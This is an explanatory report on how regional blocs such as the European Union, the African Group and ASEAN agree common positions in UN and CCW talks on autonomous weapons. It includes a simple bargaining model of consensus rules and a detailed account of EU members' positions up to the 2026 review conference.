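# How regional blocs form common positions on military AI, and what this predicts for frontier AI talks

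## Autonomous weapons talks and the groups that speak in them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and most of them also speak through groups. The 27 members of the European Union agree on statements before meetings, African states do the same through the African Group, and Latin American and Caribbean states have written declarations at their own conferences. A common position is a text that a bloc's members have agreed to and that someone presents in the bloc's name. Many of the same blocs now take part in international talks on frontier AI, which cover the most capable general-purpose AI models and the risks particular to them. Those talks are only a few years old, so the longer-running weapons talks are a useful record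 of how blocs behave when a few powerful states are developing a technology and most states are not.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The usual example is Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks air defence radars. It is a small uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target, then destroys itself in the attack. The crew chooses where to send it, and its onboard seeker finds the radar. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" in the brochure *HARPY* (2025). Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 loitering munitions and found that manufacturers advertise most as needing an operator's approval for each strike. They add that nobody outside the armies concerned can say whether Harpy has ever flown a mission in its autonomous mode.

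What sets these weapons apart is the missing knowledge of the person who launches them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, describes the mechanism in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors pick up heat, movement, shape or a radar signal, software compares the reading with a general "target profile", and a match triggers the strike. The user therefore does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. None of this requires artificial intelligence. A landmine fits the description, as UNODA's *What are LAWS?*, a page of the UN's disarmament office, points out. (LAWS, for "lethal autonomous weapons systems", is the term in UN documents.)

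Military AI covers much more than autonomous weapons, including logistics, surveillance, cyber operations and decision-support systems, which sift intelligence and propose targets to a human who then decides. The ICRC treats decision-support systems as a separate category from autonomous weapons in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, though it worries that officers will rely too heavily on their output. The distinction matters for diplomacy because, within military AI, only autonomous weapons have their own negotiating forum.

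### Where states negotiate, and how each forum decides

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention provides a framework, and its protocols limit particular weapons. Protocol IV, for example, bans blinding laser weapons. The parties meet in Geneva every year, and at longer intervals for a review conference. They decide by consensus, without a vote, so a single participating party can block a proposal by objecting.

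The rule also applies to procedural matters. In September 2025 three groups of states that supply the chairs of CCW meetings told the secretariat that they had no candidate for the annual meeting in November. A month later one of them, the Non-Aligned Movement, nominated a Ugandan ambassador on the understanding that the meeting would be cut to one day and have no general debate. The parties agreed by a silence procedure, in which a written proposal passes unless someone objects before a deadline. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks.

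In the UN General Assembly, a few states cannot block a resolution, because each of the 193 members has one vote and none has a veto. Drafts on disarmament go first to the First Committee, where every member state sits, and then to the full Assembly. Most pass by simple majority, though the Charter requires two thirds for certain important questions. But these resolutions are not binding. The Assembly uses them to make recommendations, request reports or set up meetings. In its first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, it asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and others, according to *UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023) by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. Its first resolution on military AI in general followed on 24 December 2024, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, and led to a report by the Secretary-General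 on uses other than autonomous weapons. A majority in the Assembly can also open treaty negotiations over the objections of the most powerful states. It did so in 2016 for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which binds only the states that have joined it.

The third kind of forum is outside the UN. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Each produced a voluntary text that each state present could choose whether to endorse, so no state could block it. More than 50 countries endorsed the text from The Hague and more than 60 the one from Seoul. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed at first, and the United States and China were not among them, as the newspaper Dawn reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Singapore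 research institute RSIS (2026) counted 40 signatories some weeks later, and the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45. All 45 are states, and they include only two of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Philippines and Singapore.

### From the first meetings to the 2023 mandate

The parties to the CCW took up the subject in 2013 and held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At their 2016 review conference, they created a Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes what followed. In 2019 the parties endorsed guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply in full to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. The group then stalled. It could not agree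 on a substantive report for its 2020 session or, in 2021, on how to describe its own deliberations, and its 2022 report was brief.

In November 2023 the parties gave the group a more definite task. The mandate, reproduced in the CCW's *Final report* (2025), required the group to agree by consensus on "elements of an instrument" and report to the review conference of November 2026. It was the group's first three-year mandate, according to the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. All the parties could accept the wording because "instrument" could mean a treaty, a political declaration or something less. The group finished its report on 4 September 2026. In November the review conference extended the work by two years and again left the legal form open, according to the legal news service Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on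 autonomous weapons* (2026).

### A treaty or existing law

This wording hides a disagreement over whether the world needs a binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that creates legal obligations for the states that join it. By 2018 the expert group had listed four options: a binding instrument, a political declaration, more work on how existing obligations apply, and no further legal measures. Those positions have hardly changed since.

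Neither side disputes that international humanitarian law, the body of law on the conduct of war, already applies to autonomous weapons. Russia concludes that nothing more is needed. According to an automatic transcript on the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* page, its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions. He said each state should decide for itself what form human control takes, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States also opposes treaty prohibitions and prefers voluntary norms.

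States that want a treaty reply that existing law assumes a human will judge each attack in its particular circumstances. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that is a lawful target while it carries soldiers and becomes protected again when it returns to its route. A weapon's target profile may not register the change. Austria worries that without common rules each state will write its own interpretation of the law. But the ICRC itself reads existing law as already forbidding weapons whose effects the user cannot limit. If that reading is right, a treaty would partly repeat the law, which weakens the case for one. The ICRC answers that developers and commanders need the limits stated explicitly, and that some necessary rules go further than current law, above all a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

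Most treaty proposals take a two-tier approach, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest. The ICRC would prohibit weapons too unpredictable for their users to understand and weapons that target humans directly. For all others, it would limit the type of target, the area, duration and scale of the operation, and the presence of civilians, and would require human supervision. A radar-hunting weapon such as Harpy would be restricted rather than prohibited, as long as its behaviour was predictable. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who in 2023 urged states to conclude a treaty by 2026, would instead prohibit weapons that function without human control or oversight and that nobody can use lawfully. Two governments can therefore both support the two-tier approach but disagree on whether a weapon that targets soldiers should be legal.

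### The rolling text

The expert group's working draft included both tiers but left its legal status open. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, proposed this "rolling text" in August 2024. He built it from states' proposals and revised it after each round of talks. He says it moved delegations away from political positioning and towards legal, military and technical detail. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the proviso that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

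That version has five parts, which delegates call boxes. Box I characterises a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention in those tasks. A system still meets this definition if an operator sets the target's parameters beforehand, so Harpy would qualify. Box II restates existing law. Box III contains the prohibitions, such as a ban on using a LAWS whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. For LAWS that are not prohibited, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" through measures such as limits on targets, area, duration and number of engagements, and a way to switch the weapon off. Box IV deals with legal reviews, testing, training and bias, and Box V with accountability.

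The prohibitions use "it is prohibited", but the measures for human control and most of Box IV use "States should". Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some observers objected to this wording at a consultation in January 2026 and wanted legal reviews, testing and training to be duties.

The November 2024 draft prohibited the use of LAWS that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. A year later, the draft described that control only as "needed". In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", which many others resisted, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. By July the draft had lost a clause limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and it had no ban on targeting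 people. The ICRC regretted both points in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), but still judged the draft strong enough to start treaty negotiations. The draft also required that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, a requirement whose absence some observers had criticised in January. More text was cut in the last week. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced late deletions and changes, leaving the result well below his country's expectations, though he too wanted it to serve as the basis for a treaty.

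### Who speaks for whom

Three kinds of group take part in the talks. One is the regional organisation, which has its own charter, members and organs. The European Union is the clearest example. It attends CCW meetings as an observer, like the ICRC, while its member states attend as parties. It can speak and submit papers, but only parties can object to a decision.

A negotiating group is a set of states that coordinate their statements in a UN forum, where one of them usually reads the agreed text aloud. The group itself has no seat. The African Group in Geneva works this way. It spoke at the CCW's annual meeting in 2024, as did the Arab Group, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*. Some negotiating groups also nominate the people who chair meetings, as the Non-Aligned Movement did when it chose the Ugandan ambassador.

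Cross-regional coalitions form around a single issue, and a state joins by signing. In September 2025, 42 states declared that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs Into Details* (2025) lists the declaration among the session's highlights. By the end of the March 2026 session, the number had passed 70 after a group of African states joined.

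One government can use all these channels at once. Ireland backed six of the 19 working papers for the CCW's November 2025 meeting: one of its own, one from the European Union and four with different sets of partners. The European Union was the only bloc to submit a paper as a bloc.

| Bloc | Kind of group | Members | Where it mainly speaks on military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Regional organisation | 27 | CCW (as observer), First Committee |
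| African Union | Regional organisation | 55 | Its own organs in Addis Ababa |
| African Group | Negotiating group | 54 | CCW, First Committee |
| Latin American and Caribbean states | No single body; includes the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), a regional organisation | 33 states, 15 of them in CARICOM with Montserrat, a British territory, counted | Regional conferences, First Committee |
| ASEAN | Regional organisation | 11 | Defence ministers' meetings, First Committee |
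| Non-Aligned Movement | Negotiating group | About 120 | CCW, First Committee |
| Arab Group | Negotiating group | 22 | CCW, First Committee |
| BRICS | Grouping of large emerging economies, without a charter | 10, or 11 with Saudi Arabia, whose status is unclear | Its own summits |

The blocs in the table share many members. Egypt belongs to five of them, but it is only a signatory to the CCW, so it can submit papers, as it did in 2026, but cannot block a decision. Bloc members in Southeast Asia also differ in their CCW status. At the November 2025 meeting, Laos, the Philippines and Singapore took part as parties, while Myanmar and Thailand were observers.

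## How a group of states arrives at one statement

Most groups prepare a joint statement in roughly the same way. Someone drafts a text, the members' governments comment on it, the group checks whether every member can accept it, and one state or official reads it out. Members then say in their own speeches whether they support it. Groups differ mainly in who writes the draft and whether a single member can block it.

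### From first draft to delivery

The first draft comes from the group's secretariat or, if it has none, from the member chairing or coordinating the group at the time. A regional organisation has permanent staff to do this, while a negotiating group may depend on a few diplomats at one member's mission to the UN. Drafters tend to start from the previous year's statement, because the members have already accepted its wording. Members can easily object to a sentence at this stage, because nobody outside the group has seen the text and the drafter can soften the sentence without explaining why.

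Each mission then sends the draft to its capital. The foreign ministry consults other relevant ministries, such as defence, and tells its diplomats to accept the text, ask for changes or refuse. Once a capital has objected, its diplomats cannot drop the objection without asking again. Sometimes the capital sends no instructions. One UN diplomat said in a 2010 interview that a minister might take days to decide, by which time the discussion was already under way.

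To test agreement, the group holds a coordination meeting or uses a silence procedure, as the CCW parties did in 2025. Under a silence procedure, the text is agreed unless a member openly objects, so a mission still waiting for instructions counts as agreeing. The method also works for much larger bodies. The General Assembly used it to adopt a resolution on COVID-19 in spring 2020, when the pandemic kept delegates from meeting in person, according to Global Policy Forum's *COVID-19 & UN Silence Procedure* (2020).

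If one member "breaks silence", the draft goes back to its author, who usually tries to narrow the wording to what all members agree on. The Group of 77, a negotiating group of more than 130 developing countries, did this in a statement on the rules for a treaty's conference of the parties. Its members had discussed whether the quorum should be a simple majority or two thirds. The statement endorsed neither and said the main point was to keep the conference able to take decisions. A group can also delay its full position. In early 2026 the Group of 77 had not finished its internal consultations on a draft when a UN working group met, so its speaker gave preliminary comments and promised a written submission. If neither approach works, the coordinator can delete the disputed paragraph or give up the joint statement, and the willing members can then sign their own text.

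Not every group gives each member a veto. Laatikainen and Smith (2017), in *The multilateral politics of UN diplomacy*, write that the European Union, the Nordic Group, the Arab Group and the Latin American and Caribbean Group work by consensus. They link majority decisions with larger groups, such as the African Group and the Non-Aligned Movement. In those groups, a text can go ahead over a member's objection, and that member states its own view separately.

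Once the text is ready, the group benefits from the speaking order. In General Assembly debates, chairs of groups and the European Union speak after visiting leaders and ministers but before all other states, according to the 2017 handbook of the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs. This helps when the list is long. At the First Committee's meeting of 24 October 2025, 70 speakers were still waiting when the session opened. The Dominican Republic's delegate had just reached the last topic of the speech when the microphone went off.

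Members who can no longer change a group's text can still choose how closely to stand by it. Most "align" or "associate" themselves with the statement, which makes it part of their own position, and then add points "in a national capacity". According to the automatic transcript on the United Nations' *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting* (2025) page, Singapore and Indonesia both aligned with the statements of ASEAN and the Non-Aligned Movement. Indonesia then called for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons as a matter of urgency, while Singapore called the expert group the appropriate forum for discussing them and did not mention a binding instrument. Algeria aligned with three groups, the Non-Aligned Movement, the Arab Group and the African Group.

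A member that cannot accept a passage may dissociate itself from that passage or from the whole statement. The statement remains the group's, and groups generally survive such defections, as Laatikainen and Smith point out, though the other members put pressure on would-be defectors. A whole group can make a similar choice about someone else's text. In September 2022, the Group of 77 decided not to break silence on a resolution about arrangements for the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders. It joined the consensus and delivered an "explanation of position" (Group of 77, 2022), which is the usual way to record one's reading of a text without blocking it.

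### A model with five members

We can see how much the decision rule matters in a small model. Suppose five states are negotiating a common position on autonomous weapons, with strictness rated from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a complete ban). Their preferences are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9. If they fail to agree, the group stays silent, which counts as 0.

Each member judges a text by how far it is from the member's own preference. Silence is 2 points from the first member's preference, so that member accepts any text up to 2 points away, which means any text up to 4. In general, a member with preference p accepts a text t if |t − p| ≤ p, which means t lies between 0 and 2p. A member is indifferent exactly at its limit, which the model treats as acceptance. The five limits are 4, 8, 12, 16 and 18. The last three are beyond the end of the scale, so those members would rather sign a complete ban than say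 nothing.

If every member has a veto, the group can therefore agree on nothing stricter than 4. If the most reluctant member may stand aside, the next most reluctant member's limit applies and the ceiling rises to 8. If members decide by majority vote and can propose any amendment, they settle on 6, the median preference. The members at 6, 8 and 9 would vote for 6 against any lower number, and the members at 2, 4 and 6 would vote for it against any higher one.

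Those ceilings limit what a group could agree on, but the text it adopts depends on who drafts it. The table assumes that the drafter knows the others' limits and proposes the text closest to its own preference that they would accept.

| Drafter's preference | Every member must accept | Most reluctant member may stand aside | Majority vote, free amendments | Majority vote on the drafter's text only |
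|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 9 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 9 |

Under unanimity, the result is 2 or 4, depending on who drafts the text. When the most reluctant member drafts, it proposes 2 and the others sign, since even the member at 9 prefers a weak text to none. A group with a rotating chair could therefore publish a text twice as strict one year as the next without any government changing its position. The choice of drafter matters more when one member may stand aside, and most when a majority votes on a single text that nobody can amend. The drafter loses this advantage only when members can freely amend the text.

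When a group needs consensus, the most reluctant member may prefer a text at 2, but the others can push it up to 4 because that member also loses something if the group stays silent. People often call the result of consensus the "lowest common denominator", and Laatikainen and Smith use the phrase for what can happen in such groups. Taken literally, it means a text at 2, so it fits only if the reluctant member drafts the text or does not mind silence. A government may not mind silence if it is happy to speak for itself or already likes another bloc's statement. If it lost nothing from silence, the highest text it would accept would fall from 4 to 2.

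New members also have very different effects under the two rules. Adding one state that prefers 1 would lower the unanimity ceiling from 4 to 2. Adding ten states that prefer 9 would leave the ceiling at 4 but raise the median from 6 to 9. Under unanimity, a group's size matters only because a larger group is more likely to include a very reluctant member.

In the model, every member knows the others' preferences, but real governments can bluff. If the member at 2 persuades the others that it prefers 1, they will think its limit is 2 and offer exactly the text it wants. However, a more ambitious drafter may call the bluff, or two members may bluff at once and cause the talks to fail.

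Real texts also cover many points, and a text's strictness on one is a poor guide to its strictness on another. Members care about some points more than others, and they can agree on a word that each reads differently, as the CCW parties did with "instrument" in 2023. The model also leaves out persuasion and pressure, and it treats preferences as fixed, an assumption that Laatikainen and Smith doubt. Many governments have no defined interest in much of what the UN discusses, and their diplomats may learn what the national position is by working in the group. Such a state has no prior preference to compromise when it joins the group's statement.

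### Trades, capitals and small delegations

Members can trade when they negotiate more than one subject. The member that prefers 2 refuses a text at 6, because that text is 4 points from its preference, compared with 2 under silence. Suppose the others add a paragraph on another subject that this member values at 3 points. The package now leaves it 1 point better off than silence, so it signs. The paragraph raises its limit from 4 to 7, and everyone else accepts 7 as well. The addition could be a sentence on the sovereign right to acquire arms, a right that Algeria, Indonesia and Sri Lanka all stressed in the First Committee on 24 October 2025. Standing groups that cover many subjects have more to trade than a coalition formed around a single issue, and their members can return a favour in a later negotiation.

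Diplomats cannot make such trades freely, because their governments have to accept the result. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this in 1988 as a two-level game, in which a negotiator bargains with foreign counterparts at one level and with ministries, parliament and interest groups at home at the other. The agreements that would win approval at home are the negotiator's "win-set", and a deal is possible only where the win-sets of all sides overlap. In the five-member model, a single defence ministry that rejects anything above 3 lowers the unanimity ceiling to 3, even if it is in the country that prefers 6 and the foreign ministry there would sign a stricter text.

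A small win-set can also be an advantage. A negotiator who can credibly say "my parliament will never accept this" may win a concession, as long as the other side would rather concede than lose the deal. A bloc's members play the parliament's role, because their coordinator bargains from a text they have already agreed on and usually cannot depart from it without going back to them. Laatikainen and Smith accept that this may help the European Union in negotiations, but warn that it can backfire, since other states resist a position presented to them as non-negotiable. When delegations cut text late, as they did in the last week of the expert group's talks in 2026, a coordinator who needs fresh agreement from every member may also not get it in time.

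Small delegations face a different problem, because they often have no instructions. Brazys and Panke studied resolutions that return to the General Assembly year after year and found that some states vote on them much more consistently than others. They conclude that states with limited finances cannot work out a principled position of their own on every resolution. A group gives such a state a ready-made position and information about what other delegations want. But members without a view of their own raise no objections, which gives the drafters more influence and allows a stricter text than the group would have reached if every capital had studied it. Support for such a text may be weak, since those members have less reason to defend it when a powerful state asks them to reconsider.

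### Which blocs speak, and which succeed

Much of what political scientists know about blocs in UN negotiations comes from Diana Panke and her co-authors Stefan Lang and Anke Wiedemann. Their book *Regional Actors in Multilateral Negotiations* covers every regional organisation and group active in more than 500 negotiations, according to the European Consortium for Political Research's announcement *A major new contribution to the emerging field of comparative regionalism* (2018). They used statistical analysis to explain who takes part, and three case studies to compare how far blocs got what they wanted. The case studies cover the Arms Trade Treaty negotiations, one negotiation in the International Whaling Commission and one in the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

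*Regional organisations in the UNGA* (Panke, Lang and Wiedemann, 2017) explains how active a bloc is in the General Assembly by its ability, opportunity and willingness to speak. It finds that organisations speak more if they are small, old and well equipped, have powers that match the subjects under negotiation, and have good formal access to the UN. The European Union, ASEAN and the Caribbean Community were among the more vocal, and the African Union was among the less vocal.

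Security talks show some of the same patterns. Political scientists coded by hand the official records of 102 negotiations between 2008 and 2012 in six security forums, including the First Committee and the Security Council, and recorded whether each speaker represented one state or a region. Of 4,673 contributions by states, 158, or 3.4%, were made on behalf of a region. The European Union was the most vocal bloc, followed by the African Group, the Caribbean Community and the South American trade bloc Mercosur, which each spoke in roughly a sixth to a quarter of the negotiations.

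Regional speeches were more common in forums that have many members or admit more regional organisations as observers. They were rarer where decisions need consensus, probably because a coordinator who speaks for 50 states in a voting body is also announcing up to 50 votes, while under consensus one state can block as effectively as 50. This finding is relevant to the CCW, which also decides by consensus. But the decision rule is not the only influence, since the Arms Trade Treaty talks had the highest share of regional speeches of the six forums even though the treaty's 2012 conference worked by consensus.

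The records also show that states with larger armed forces were more likely to speak for a region, which contradicts the idea that weak states speak through blocs for protection. Perhaps the militarily stronger states lead in forming the bloc's position and then present it. In the security forums, organisations with more members present spoke more, which does not match the results from the General Assembly. Size probably both helps and hinders, since a bigger bloc has more potential speakers but also more members to reconcile.

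Counting how often a group speaks is easier than measuring whether it succeeds. Large groups have an advantage in voting bodies because "the more members a group has, the more yes-buttons their members can push", as Panke wrote in an earlier article. But the members must also vote the same way, and scholars disagree about why those of large groups often don't. Panke attributes it to size, while Laatikainen and Smith attribute it to the decision rule, because a majority can adopt a text that some members never accepted. The five-member model supports Laatikainen and Smith's explanation. A text at 6 leaves the member at 2 worse off than if the group had said nothing, so this member has a reason to vote against its own group. Separating the two causes would require comparing large groups that decide by consensus with equally large groups that vote.

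Burmester and Jankowski, in *Are Regional Organisations the Parties In the United Nations General Assembly?*, criticise the many researchers who analyse how regional organisations vote at the UN as if they were parties in a parliament. They call this a misconception, and the comparison does fail in some respects. A party can refuse to nominate a rebel at the next election, while a regional organisation has few ways to punish a member for its vote at the UN. Members may also vote alike because they agree, without any coordination.

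Speech counts have weaknesses. A bloc that speaks often may achieve little, and one that settles matters in private may hardly appear in the records. The link between observer status and speaking could also run the other way, with organisations obtaining the status because they already intend to speak. The results depend, too, on what counts as a bloc. In the security forums, the African Union never spoke in the 102 negotiations, while the African Group, with almost the same members, spoke more often than any bloc except the European Union.

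The security data also end in 2012, a year before the CCW parties took up autonomous weapons, and the CCW is not among the six forums. Panke's newer work mostly concerns the organisations themselves. In March 2026 the Freie Universität Berlin announced a dataset by Panke and Sören Stapel on the powers that 73 regional organisations held between 1945 and 2020, according to their founding texts. The dataset can show which organisations have a mandate for security or technology, but not whether they use that mandate in negotiations.

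## The European Union: unanimity and an observer's seat

The European Union has more formal rules for reaching a common position than any other bloc in the weapons talks. Its treaties give each of the 27 governments a veto over foreign and security policy, so an EU statement on autonomous weapons can go only as far as the most reluctant government allows. The EU also has less standing in the CCW than its members, because it is an observer and they are parties.

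### From Brussels to the microphone

Article 31 of the Treaty on European Union generally requires unanimity for foreign and security policy decisions. The Council, where ministers from the member states meet, can take some decisions by qualified majority, for example to carry out a policy it has already agreed, but not decisions with military or defence implications.

The same article allows "constructive abstention", in which a government declares that it will not apply a decision but accepts that the decision commits the Union. In the five-member model, letting the most reluctant member stand aside raised the ceiling from 4 to 8. The rule helps less with speeches, because the EU normally speaks on behalf of the Union and all its member states. If one government refuses outright, the other 26 can still publish a text together, as they did on Ukraine at a summit in March 2025 when Hungary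 would not join.

National diplomats in Brussels negotiate these positions in the Council's working parties, one of which deals with the UN and another with disarmament. An official of the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, usually chairs these groups and supplies the drafts. Ambassadors settle what the working parties cannot, and ministers mostly just approve the finished text. The position for the current UN year is the Council of the EU's *Council Conclusions on EU priorities at the United Nations* (2026), which ministers approved on 13 July.

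In Geneva, diplomats from the 27 missions meet at the EU delegation to turn the agreed line into a speech for a particular meeting. They can adapt it to the agenda, but must refer any new commitment to their capitals. The EU delegation then reads the speech. Until the Lisbon Treaty took effect in December 2009, the country holding the Council's six-month presidency did this. In the model, a rotating chair could make a group's text stricter or weaker from one year to the next, and a permanent drafter removes that source of variation.

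At the September 2026 preparatory meeting for the review conference, Austria, Germany, Italy, Sweden, Ireland and Spain all aligned themselves with an EU statement before the EU had delivered it, according to the automatic transcript on the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* page. Observers speak after states in the CCW, so the EU delegate spoke after 28 countries. The speech covered mines, improvised bombs, incendiary weapons, gender and the convention's budget as well as autonomous weapons, and the chair interrupted it when the five minutes ran out. A 2011 resolution gives the EU an early slot in General Assembly debates, but it does not apply to the CCW.

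### Why the EU has no law on military AI

Article 4 of the same treaty leaves national security as the "sole responsibility" of each member state. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, follows that division. It does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. A system built for an army comes under the Act if it is later used for civilian purposes. The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion by citing the treaty's division of powers and stating that public international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. EU legislators therefore left autonomous weapons to international negotiations, where the EU can take a position only if all 27 governments agree.

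The European Parliament has asked for much more than the governments have. In September 2018, it voted by 566 to 47, with 73 abstentions, to urge the Council and the member states to work towards negotiations on a binding instrument prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons. In January 2021, it repeated the call for a ban on such weapons when they are outside human control, in a wider resolution on AI that passed by 364 to 274. The narrower margin is weak evidence of falling support for a ban, because the 2021 resolution also dealt with health care, the courts and facial recognition, and members could have opposed it for any of those passages.

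Neither vote binds the Council, because Parliament does not legislate on foreign and security policy. Article 36 requires the High Representative, the EU's chief diplomat, to consult Parliament and ensure its views are duly considered. Parliament can also ask questions and make recommendations.

Parliament has more influence where it shares legislative power with the Council, as it does over industrial programmes. The 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research and development, excludes lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes against people. This gave Parliament a narrow version of its demand, because the exclusion applies only to projects that seek money from the fund. A member state can still develop such a weapon with its own money.

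### What all 27 have accepted

In the expert group's first years, the EU was already stating that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that humans must make decisions on lethal force and be accountable for them. Its later texts add detail about human control and the two tiers, and come closer to calling for negotiations.

The fullest recent version of the EU's position is a working paper that the European Union (2025) submitted with eight non-members, including Norway and Ukraine. It is dated 24 November 2025, 12 days after the shortened annual meeting, where the EU had no chance to read out its position. In the paper, the EU says that "context-appropriate human judgment and control must be retained" over autonomous weapons, wording very close to the rolling text at the time. It restates its support for the two-tier approach and calls the CCW the relevant forum,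 from which it expects "concrete results by the end of 2026". It does not specify those results, and it mentions neither a treaty nor negotiations.

In the July 2026 conclusions, the ministers went further and promised to work towards "negotiations on an instrument" on autonomous weapons, "without prejudging its nature". That last phrase comes from the expert group's 2023 mandate, which Russia and the United States had also accepted, so the 27 had agreed to nothing on the instrument's legal form that opponents of a treaty had not already accepted. Their commitment to negotiations did go beyond Russia's position. Russia refused even the word "negotiate" at the November conference, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

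The EU can call for a treaty by name when its members want one. In the paragraph before the one on autonomous weapons, the ministers demanded the "immediate commencement and early conclusion" of negotiations on a Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty, which would end the production of material for nuclear weapons. Members could easily agree on that demand, since France, the only EU member with nuclear weapons, stopped producing such material in the 1990s. By contrast, a treaty on autonomous weapons would restrict weapons that several members want to buy or build.

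By September, the EU's language had become vaguer again. In its speech to the preparatory meeting, the EU called the expert group's agreed elements "an important milestone" and promised to build on them, but did not mention negotiations or human control. The chair had asked delegations to concentrate on organisation and procedure, so the omission does not show that any government had changed its mind. Because the EU did not call for negotiations, Austria and Ireland did so in their own names.

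The open formula may have been partly a tactic, since a mandate in the CCW needs Russian and American consent and insisting on a treaty could have ended the talks early. But tactics cannot be the whole explanation, because three members publicly asked for more in November.

The conclusions also tie the EU to one forum by committing it to work on an instrument "within the framework of the CCW". Some supporters of a treaty now want to negotiate outside the convention, where Russia would have no veto. Individual EU members can join such a process, but the EU would need a new unanimous decision to support one.

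### The spread of views among the members

Austria, Belgium and Ireland make the strongest demands within the EU. In November 2026 they were among seven countries that pressed for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian. Austria's delegate had told the preparatory meeting that a negotiating mandate was "a legal, ethical, and moral imperative". Ireland's delegate said the expert group's result was less ambitious than his country had wished but gave states more than enough material to begin.

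France and Germany have moved a long way towards negotiations without committing themselves to a treaty. In 2017, they proposed a political declaration that would not have been legally binding. By September 2025, both supported the joint statement, delivered by Brazil, on negotiating from the rolling text. BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a short summary of a Guardian report on the November conference, later listed them with the United States and Britain among the states that resisted being bound. This is compatible with their support for the joint statement, which left the legal form open. The summary does not explain what the two governments objected to.

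The division is clearest in the list of signatories. *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (Varella, 2025) lists 15 EU members among the states that had endorsed the joint statement by November 2025. The 12 members that had not were Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Slovakia. The Dutch absence probably means little, because a Dutch ambassador was chairing the expert group, which gave his government reason to look neutral.

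The table compares the joint statement with what the members asked for at the preparatory meeting a year later.

| EU member | Joint statement of 2025 | Request in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Endorsed | A mandate to negotiate, with the agreed elements as the basis |
| Ireland | Endorsed | Negotiations on an instrument in the CCW |
| Belgium | Endorsed | None; presented a neutral list of options |
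| France | Endorsed | A mandate to discuss a future instrument |
| Germany | Endorsed | Further progress by consensus |
| Italy, Spain, Sweden | Endorsed | Further work in the CCW, form not specified |
| Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Slovakia | Not endorsed | Did not speak in the general debate |

Belgium wrote a working paper with France, Germany and Singapore to help delegations prepare. It listed possible mandates and instruments without recommending any, and it left out every option outside the CCW. Two months later, Belgium tried to persuade delegations with a second paper, which asked for a binding treaty within a year.

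All eight EU members that spoke in the general debate had endorsed the joint statement. None of the 12 members that had not endorsed it spoke. For a reluctant government, the EU's own speech may have been enough, because it committed no one to a treaty and spared that government from explaining its doubts in public. But their silence may not have been due to reluctance, since seven members that had endorsed the statement did not speak either.

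The clearest geographical pattern is among the EU members closest to Russia and Ukraine. In 2023, Poland joined the United States, Britain and four other countries in proposing draft articles based on existing law. Poland and the Baltic states explained their thinking about weapons treaties most openly over land mines. In March 2025, their defence ministers jointly recommended leaving the convention that bans anti-personnel mines, arguing that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown considerably and that their forces needed more freedom in choosing weapons. All four have since left.

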